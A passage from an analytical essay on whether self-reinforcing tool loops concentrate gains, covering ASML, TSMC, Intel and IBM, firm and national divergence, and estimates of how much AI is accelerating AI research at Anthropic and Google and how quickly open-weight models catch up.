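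ASML did not invent EUV lithography or pay for most of the early research. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the idea in 1986 to an audience that seemed not to believe him. American national laboratories then took it up. When the US government cut their funding, Intel organised a consortium, EUV LLC, that committed $250 million to the laboratories in 1997. An industry task force that year still ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography.

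The consortium needed a company to build the machines. Canon and Nikon of Japan led the lithography market, but the US government feared Japanese competition and would not let them join. It admitted ASML in 1999. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American company making lithography tools. According to VerWey, the consortium's former head later wrote that keeping the Japanese companies out had prevented robust competition in EUV.

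Nikon and Canon still had their own programmes, and Nikon lost ground for technical reasons too. It spent years on 157-nanometre light, which required lenses made from a brittle crystal because ordinary glass absorbs it. ASML kept the old 193-nanometre light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, an idea from Burn Lin, a researcher at its customer TSMC. When Nikon abandoned 157 nanometres in 2005, ASML had 53% of the market, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

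ASML nearly ran out of money as well. In 2012 it sold 23% of itself to Intel, Samsung and TSMC to pay for the rest of the work, and then bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources, for $2.5 billion. The first devices containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk.

ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. Nikon and Canon tried to do far more in-house and said little about their research, and Hacker thinks this limited them to what their own engineers could solve. They were closer to UberTool than ASML was, yet ASML ended up with the monopoly after buying its parts, sharing its risks with customers and taking their advice. I would not give this contrast too much weight, because Hacker also believes that Canon and Nikon would probably still dominate lithography if ASML had not got into the American consortium. Nobody can tell how the Japanese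 firms would have done with the same access.

### Why nobody has followed

A newcomer would have to reproduce ASML's network of suppliers as well as its machine. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and some are nearly as hard to replace as ASML itself. For example, Zeiss, in Germany, makes all the mirrors, and ASML owns a quarter of the Zeiss business that makes them.

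Much of the knowledge also exists only in people's heads. Hacker describes an ASML engineer telling the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese competitor, that his company could not copy ASML's products even with the blueprints. The engineer had an interest in saying so, but Chinese firms have since hired former ASML staff, and at least one former employee handed over secrets illegally, with no visible effect on the gap. Maudslay's pupils could set up a workshop after a year or two because one person could learn most of the trade, whereas an engineer who leaves ASML knows one part of a machine that has 100,000.

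The small number of machines sold also makes it harder for a second supplier to enter the market. By one estimate in Hacker, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014. ASML (2026) reports selling 300 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2025. A second supplier would have to recover a similar investment from part of that demand, while competing with a machine that already works.

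China has the strongest reason to try, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it buy an EUV machine. A Shanghai startup recently showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Experts who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. James (2026) points out in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that even for older DUV machines, Chinese plans come to about five a year, against ASML's 130. ASML shipped EUV prototypes in 2006 and took 13 more years to reach commercial production. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use that history in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* to put commercial Chinese EUV in the late 2030s, though they note that Chinese engineers can learn from ASML's path.

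If that forecast is right, ASML will have been the only commercial supplier of EUV machines for nearly twenty years. By contrast, most managers in the Yale survey expected to duplicate a rival's major process in one to three years.

ASML's lead owes little to a loop of tools building tools. Its engineers use computers containing chips made by its machines, but Nikon's engineers used such computers too. The gains that fed back into ASML's machines came from working with customers. After 2014, ASML and TSMC engineers worked together to get the machines to process 500 wafers a day for a month, and they halved the size of the tin droplets, which kept the mirrors clean for longer. ASML learned things from each machine in a factory that a rival without customers could not learn. In 2025 it put €1.3 billion into the French AI company Mistral, partly to explore using AI in its own research, but that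 was long after it had beaten its rivals.

ASML has kept a good share of the value, though much less than a monopolist might. In 2025 it earned €9.6 billion on sales of €32.7 billion, which were just under 5% of the world's chip sales. That is more than the design-software vendors get, but still a small part of what ASML's customers earn with its machines. The boom has raised its profits. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports a profit of €4.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and demand beyond ASML's planned capacity for the next two years.

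### TSMC and Intel

Any chipmaker outside China can order the same machines, but TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, has widened its lead over the others that did. Its share of the contract-manufacturing market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%.

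Experience explains some of this. A new process begins by producing many faulty chips, and engineers find the causes by making more. Irwin and Klenow's finding for memory chips, that a firm learns about three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's, gives a rough idea of the advantage. If we let market share stand for output, TSMC gets 72.5 units of learning from its own production and about 9 from everyone else's, so nearly 90% of what it learns is its own. Samsung gets 5.9 from its own and 31 from others. TSMC therefore learns a little over twice as much as Samsung while making twelve times as much, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the market shares suggest. (The sum leaves out Samsung's huge output of memory chips, which teaches it a lot too.)

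TSMC's customers also trust it because it does not sell chips of its own, and its profits pay for factories that few others could afford. In the third quarter of 2026, its net income was NT$763 billion, or 51% of its NT$1,494 billion revenue (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The company had said it would spend up to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). It is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, up from the usual four or five.

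This is a loop in which orders bring TSMC experience and money, which it uses to improve its processes and win more orders. Unlike the loop in UberTool's plan, it runs through the market, so TSMC has to keep selling to keep improving. If customers went elsewhere, TSMC would gain less experience and money to improve its processes, and would then lose more orders.

That is roughly what happened to Intel. For about two decades, until the mid-2010s, it had the world's most advanced chip factories and introduced new kinds of transistor years before anyone else. In 2012 it began selling chips whose transistors stood up from the surface like fins, and TSMC followed about three years later. Sales of processors for personal computers and servers paid for each new generation of factories.

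Then Intel's 10-nanometre process, due in about 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. Intel had tried to shrink its circuits more than usual in a single step, and to do it without EUV. TSMC's roughly comparable 7-nanometre process had arrived in 2018. Its first version did not use EUV either, so the lack of EUV can't be the whole explanation for Intel's delay. Intel had also turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. By 2014 TSMC was making chips for Apple, and was getting the production volume from phones that Intel had once got from computers.

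Intel did more than any other company to make EUV possible, but this did not give it sole use of the technology. It led the American consortium, and in 2012 it committed $4 billion to ASML, while Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first chips made with EUV in 2019, and Intel did not ship its own until the end of 2023.

Of the companies in this group, Intel came closest to UberTool's loop, because its processors ran the in-house software that engineers used to design the next ones. Intel had already lost its technical lead by 2020, but it still earned $20.9 billion that year on revenue of $77.9 billion. It then fell further behind, and in 2024 it lost $18.8 billion. A strong loop should have helped a company with that much money and so many good tools to recover, so Intel's decline fits the estimate of less than 0.1 for the loop's gain.

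### IBM

IBM's dominance lasted longer. From the late 1950s to the 1980s it usually had around 70% of the market for mainframes, the large computers that banks, airlines and government offices used. Its most important product was the System/360 of 1964, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. Customers could start with a small machine and move to a bigger one without rewriting their programs, and each program they wrote gave them another reason to stay with IBM.

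IBM began using computers to design computers early, but its competitors could do so too. They lacked IBM's customers, salesmen and repair staff, which are again Teece's complementary assets. RCA, a large electronics company, sold cheaper machines that could run many System/360 programs, but it left the business in 1971 with heavy losses.

Several things weakened IBM's lead. The US government sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969, and five months later IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a market. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, credits antitrust policy with forcing this change and opening the way for companies such as Microsoft. Gene Amdahl, a chief designer of the System/360, left IBM in 1970 and was selling a faster, compatible machine by 1975. But IBM survived this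 competition, and the government dropped its case in 1982.

Cheap microprocessors hurt IBM more. IBM built its 1981 personal computer quickly from parts anyone could buy, with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Within two years, other firms were selling machines that ran the same programs. Customers moved work from mainframes to small computers. IBM made a record profit of $6.6 billion in 1984, about 14% of its revenue, but lost a total of nearly $16 billion from 1991 to 1993.

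IBM still makes almost all the world's mainframes, but the mainframe is no longer the centre of computing. UberTool would face the same danger if it committed to one set of tools and someone outside found a different set.

### The best firms and the rest

These companies may be part of a wider change, as there is some evidence that good methods now spread more slowly than they used to. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), OECD economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest, using data from 24 countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker grew by about 2.8% a year in the top manufacturing firms and 0.6% in the others. In services, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over twelve years, those rates widen the gap by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services.

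The frontier is a new list of firms each year, so this could happen even if the firms at the top kept changing. But Andrews and colleagues also found that firms entering the frontier came increasingly from those already close to it, and that firms far behind were catching up more slowly than before.

In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain several trends in the United States, including more concentrated industries, higher profits and fewer new firms. They built a model in which a leader and a follower compete in each industry, and the follower sometimes learns what the leader knows. They tested four explanations, among them lower corporate taxes and higher costs of entry, and slower learning by followers best reproduced the trends together. In related work, they report that the top 1% of patenting firms raised their share of new patents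 from about 35% in the early 1980s to nearly half. This evidence is indirect, because Akcigit and Ates did not observe knowledge failing to spread but inferred it from the trends it would produce.

Other causes could produce a similar pattern. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to use again, so it favours firms with large sales, even if every competitor knows how it works. OECD research in 2021 by Carol Corrado and colleagues found that the productivity gap had grown more in industries that relied heavily on software, data and other intangible assets. Measured productivity also rises when a firm can charge more for the same product, though Andrews and colleagues thought that higher prices explained only part of the gap. Frey stresses politics, citing Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon's finding that lobbying by established firms explains rising American concentration better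 than economies of scale do. He also blames agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, which prevent the kind of job moves that spread so much knowledge from Maudslay's works and Xerox PARC.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In a 2018 Bank of England study, Patrick Schneider found that Britain's slowdown after the financial crisis came mainly from the top of the distribution, where the best firms had stopped improving on one another as fast as before. Ryan Decker and John Haltiwanger documented in 2023 that American business formation, sluggish for decades, jumped in 2020 and stayed high. I think diffusion between firms probably slowed in many countries after about 2000, but the size of the change is uncertain, and a 30% wider gap across an industry is much smaller than UberTool would need.

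### Industrial countries and everyone else

Gains from better tools were divided most unevenly between regions, and the gap lasted for more than a century. Paul Bairoch, an economic historian, estimated in 1982 that the regions later called the Third World made 73% of the world's manufactures in 1750 and 11% in 1900. The early figures are little better than informed guesses, but the direction of the change is well established. Britain's share rose from about 2% to a peak of 23% in 1880, then fell to 18.5% by 1900, when the United States had 23.6%. So Britain was losing its lead over other industrial countries while the group was still pulling further ahead of the rest of the world.

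The industrial countries stayed close to one another in manufacturing afterwards. *The Global History of Machine Tools*, from the Centre for History and Economics, reports that factories in a dozen countries were making high-performance aircraft by the thousand in the 1940s. The productivity gap between American and European manufacturing seems to have stayed about the same for most of the twentieth century, so both were improving at a similar and very rapid pace.

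Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long countries took to adopt new technologies in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

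In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that over two centuries, poor countries' lag behind rich ones in first adopting technologies shrank, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used those technologies grew. A country could get its first telephone fairly early and still have very few of them. The lags mattered more to the divergence of incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use mattered more in the twentieth.

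Gains can spread quickly among a group of countries that copy one another and still stay concentrated in that group. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year. A country ten years behind the leader is then behind by a factor of 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, which hard work and a few lucky inventions could overcome. For a country a hundred years behind, the factor is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7. Fast copying also speeds up progress for every member of the group, because each can build on what the others find. So the openness that keeps any member from dominating the others can also widen the group's lead over countries that learn slowly.

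Outsiders could often buy the machines. By 1910, mills in India, China and Japan were spinning cotton on much the same equipment as mills in Lancashire. But Gregory Clark, in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), calculated that one worker in a New England mill did the work of 1.5 workers in Britain or nearly six in India, China or Japan. The reason is still in dispute, and Clark doubted that training or management could explain it. Being able to buy a tool cheaply was not enough to get most of its benefit. Japan nonetheless joined the leading group within a few decades. It had kept its own government, which could choose what to import and whom to hire.

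Many countries lost that choice. Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, according to Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Steam gunboats could carry soldiers up rivers against the current, and quinine kept more of them alive in malarial regions. Breech-loading rifles, a product of the new machine tools, let small forces defeat large ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50.

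Technology was only one cause, and some of it predated industry. Europeans already held that 35% before most of their factories existed, and they often relied on local allies and on divisions among the people they conquered. But the European powers clearly thought their weapons mattered. Although they were competing for colonies, they agreed at a conference in Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern rifles to most of Africa. Ethiopia bought large numbers of rifles anyway, and in 1896 it defeated an Italian army at Adwa.

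This is the hardest case for anyone reassured by the spread of machine tools. No British engineering firm or single country kept the gains, but that made very little difference to people in Africa and much of Asia. Still, the case does not show that UberTool's plan would work, because the group that pulled ahead contained thousands of competing firms, and a firm that cut itself off from them would have fallen behind too.

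### Were the four cases chosen for their endings?

Machine tools, compilers, chip-design software and interactive computing are among the most favorable cases for showing that gains from tools always spread. They were chosen because they are unusually clear examples of tools that help to make their successors, and because Engelbart was Hanson's own test case. But a technology that spreads also leaves more evidence, such as manuals written by students, invoices kept by customers and interviews with former employees. If a firm had quietly used a clever set of tools to run a very profitable business for thirty years, historians might know it only as a well-managed company.

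Whether gains look concentrated also depends on which steps we count as part of the loop. If we count only chip design, gains seem to spread, because three vendors sell the software to nearly everyone. But chips help make chips only if the loop includes the factories, and it then passes through ASML and TSMC, whose businesses are among the most concentrated in the world.

Four cases would be too few to estimate a probability well even if they were a fair sample. Let *p* be the chance that a technology of this kind gives its owner lasting dominance. The chance of seeing no such result in four independent cases is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 24% when *p* is 0.3 and 6% when *p* is 0.5, so four cases can't rule out a *p* of 0.5 at the usual 5% level. These cases were also not independent, because American military money, university laboratories and antitrust law helped to spread three of the four. If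 they amount to only two independent cases, even a *p* of 0.75 would be compatible with the record.

ASML, TSMC, Intel and IBM are included here because they stayed ahead, so adding them does not remove the sample's selection bias. A better test would choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper did something similar in 1982, when they tracked the number of producers of 46 new products. The number typically rose, levelled off and then fell as weaker firms left. Industries with few survivors are therefore common, and most of those products were not tools used in their own production.

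Selection bias is a much smaller problem when asking whether a firm could achieve UberTool's full ambition of using its tools to take over most industries. Such a firm would be impossible to miss, and none has emerged from any technology since the Industrial Revolution, not just from four technologies. The record is weakest on outcomes in between that have happened, such as a firm dominating one important tool for twenty years or a group of countries dominating the rest of the world for a century.

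## How strong is the loop when AI does AI research?

The earlier tools could not design their own successors, but AI systems can do some of that work. They write training code, suggest changes to algorithms, run experiments and interpret the results. A better model therefore lets a laboratory do more research without hiring anyone.

AI laboratories can also put improvements to use in their own research faster. Boston Manufacturing could build only a limited number of looms a year, and chip designers wait months for a factory to make their chips, but an AI laboratory can copy a better model onto all its chips within hours. Training is the slowest step. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months for a new leading model and much less for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model.

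By late 2025 some programmers were working much as Engelbart had planned to. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes teams that spent more time improving their AI tools than using them. Jesse Vincent, a software entrepreneur, wrote a set of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude, and one of the first explained how to write more instructions. Claude tested new instructions by checking that it failed at a sample task without them and succeeded with them. A Microsoft team used a toolkit called Amplifier to build parts of Amplifier. These teams reported that their productivity kept climbing, but the largest project Amplifier's team had reported was Amplifier itself. As with Engelbart's laboratory, it was hard to tell how much the tools helped with anything else.

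### Three loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the methods for using a trained model, while the stock of chips stays fixed. In another, AI designs better chips, and in the third, it makes more of them.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | What the laboratory still needs from others | Chance of acceleration |
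|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | Training, about three months | Chips and electricity | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting factories and making new chips, many months | Chip designs, factories and their equipment | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, and mining their materials | Building factories, years | Factories, mines, robots and power | About 80% |

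The last column gives Forethought's rough March 2025 estimates of the chance that each loop alone would keep progress accelerating once AI did all the work. The estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation. Chip production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas researchers use up the easier ideas. UberTool would want the software loop because one firm could run nearly all of it, but Forethought thinks that loop is the least likely of the three to sustain itself.

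### Returns to software research

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much a laboratory can achieve with a given amount of computing.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but the effort now arrives twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

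2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If it is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the one before, and if it is 0.8, each takes 19% more. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, any number of doublings would fit within about nine months. Training time and physical limits would disrupt this pattern well before then.

To get from *r* to the loop gain, *k*, we also need to know how much a better tool adds to research effort. Let *e* be the number of doublings of effective effort that come from one doubling of the technology. Then

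*k* = *e* × *r*.

Chips show why both matter. Effective effort had to rise by about a third for each doubling of transistors, which makes *r* about 2.4. But design software improved by only 17% per doubling, so *e* was 0.23 and *k* about 0.55. If AI did all the research, *e* could approach 1, which would bring *k* close to *r*. Automation could therefore turn a weak loop into a strong one even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

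Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast a type of software became more efficient with how fast the effort put into it grew. Epoch AI, a research group, obtained values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several fields. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought adjusted such figures for AI and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* were 0.4, each doubling of efficiency would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the loop would soon fade. If it were 3.6, each doubling would take 39% less time than the last.

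The range is wide partly because effort is hard to measure. Suppose the software for training language models becomes three times as efficient in a year, which is 1.6 doublings. Then *r* is 1.6 if cumulative effort doubles over the same year, 1 if it triples, and 2.7 if it grows by half. Possible measures of effort, such as a laboratory's staff, its spending and the number of published papers, can easily grow at rates that differ by this much. Laboratories were also buying more chips throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from bigger experiments.

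### Are chips for experiments the bottleneck?

Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, and a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments. If the added researchers were AI systems, the shortage would be worse, because they would need chips to run too.

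Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that combines two inputs, here research labour *L* and computing *C*:

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Both inputs start at 1, and the number ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.4, a value in the range that economists often find for workers and machinery, ten times as much labour raises output only 2.4 times with the other input unchanged. Even unlimited labour could not raise it more than 5.7 times. That limit falls to 2 times if ρ is −1, and there is no limit if ρ is zero or more.

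In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute computing and research labour for each other, using data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Substitution seemed easy when they compared total computing with research labour, but hardly possible when they allowed for the fact that experiments on leading models need more computing every year. Four laboratories are too few to decide between the two results.

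Davidson offers several replies to the bottleneck argument. Better researchers choose better experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small models. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. Finally, for years the largest training runs grew about as fast as laboratories' total computing, so the number of full-size experiments they could run hardly rose, yet software kept improving. I find this last reply the most persuasive because its evidence comes from AI research, not from factories.

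A newer result, however, suggests that a shortage of chips could weaken the loop. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested how much particular inventions had contributed to the efficiency of AI training since 2012. Most of the gain they could account for came from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with the amount of computing, so small experiments would have undervalued it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might miss the next such invention, or find it and gain less from it than past trends suggest.

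So the shortage of chips probably keeps *e* below 1 even with full automation. If *r* is 1.2, *e* only has to fall below 0.83 for *k* to fall below 1.

### Measuring the help that researchers get

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, has also improved AI training directly. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important arithmetic routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. The routine evidently accounted for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These gains are valuable at Google's scale, but a 1% saving in training does very little to improve the next AlphaEvolve. The system works only on problems whose solutions can be tested automatically.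 It used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

Experiments that measure how much AI speeds people up have become harder to run. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. METR tried again with newer tools but judged the data unreliable (METR, 2026). More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study lost the people AI probably helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but could not say how much.

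Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies a researcher's total output had more than doubled. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then reducing coding time to zero would let researchers finish at most twice as many projects and produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that researchers must also be using code in place of other work, which they would do only if it helped them get more done.

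Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post described a team that could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. If most of the extra code at Anthropic tests ideas that fail, eight times the code might bring only a little more progress.

### Anthropic's pace doubles

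To find out whether AI speeds up research as a whole, one can instead measure how fast a laboratory's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

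The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times.

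Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Progress on less clear-cut work may therefore have been slower.

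METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

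These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributed 0.72, and everything else contributed 1.18. In the series for *k*, the share of the total that comes through the loop is *k* itself, so

*k* ≈ 0.72 / 1.9 ≈ 0.38.

The same calculation gives 0.23 with a pace of 1.4 and 0.51 with a pace of 2.8. The method ignores AI's help before October 2025 and treats *k* as constant, though it is probably rising. Even so, it puts the loop above the compiler's, which is at most 0.2, and near the 0.5 estimated for chips, though the chip estimate was probably too high.

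A constant *k* of 0.38 would make progress about 1.6 times as fast as without AI's help, and hold it there. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounded instead, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, *k* would have to keep rising past 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic was still adding chips, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock.

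Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered a doubling plausible in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

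Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it. In early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing.

### Google finds no speed-up

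A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was taking over some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He defined the term fairly broadly, as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

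Both statements could be true. AI could be doing much of Google's research while only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, as design software did for chips. Progress may also have sped up in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company's products. Google's findings also don't have to match Anthropic's, since the two labs may use AI differently.

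### What a laboratory makes for itself

Leading AI laboratories depend on outsiders nearly as much as PARC did. Most buy or rent chips designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon. TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, using ASML's machines. Laboratories also buy electricity, rent data centres, and pay other firms for experts who write and grade training examples. Much of the laboratories' software is built on PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta developed.

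They take many of their central ideas from public research too. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. In 2022 DeepMind published a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason by rewarding correct answers.

We can turn this list into a rough in-house share, *s*. In early 2025 Forethought estimated that effective training compute, which combines chips and software, was doubling about every three months, or four times a year. Epoch AI had estimated in 2024 that better software made language-model training about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.6 doublings. Software therefore supplied about 40% of the growth, and the rest came from more and better chips, which the laboratories bought. If a laboratory makes half of the software progress it uses, *s* is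 about 20%. If it makes between a third and four-fifths, *s* is between 13% and 32%. Google's share should be higher, because it designs its own chips.

If in-house software research accounts for 20% of a laboratory's progress, that research would have to become six times as productive to double the total. METR's figures imply that AI raised Anthropic's pace by 72%, which would require its researchers to be 4.6 times as productive as before. That is possible, since Kwa argued only that productivity had more than doubled, but it seems high. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives a more believable 2.6. Alternatively, Anthropic's in-house share may be well above 20%, because laboratories now publish less of their best work and because improvements made after the main training run may matter more than effective training compute suggests.

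The loop can also increase the in-house share, which hardly happened with the earlier tools. Suppose, for software alone, that a laboratory makes half of its own progress. With full automation and a *k* of 1.2, its own loop gain is only 0.6, the same as for each of the two laboratories in Burtsev's example. If its research becomes five times as productive while everyone else's stays the same, its share rises to five-sixths and its own loop gain to 1. It could then sustain the acceleration without outside ideas, though it would still need other firms' chips. But if its rivals automate their research too, or obtain its improvements, its share may never get that high.

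## How fast do advances in AI reach rivals?

Mansfield had to ask managers how long their rivals took to catch up. With AI, testers can give every model the same tasks and compare release dates. Most testers compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine what it does, so anyone can download and run it.

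### Three months, six months or a week

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

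A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. It also uses the date the weights were published, which can be later than the model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, so Moonshot was only one to two months behind Anthropic's public models.

Two broader averages of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

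Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. Epoch AI has a version of its index based on cybersecurity tests. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

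The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held since July.

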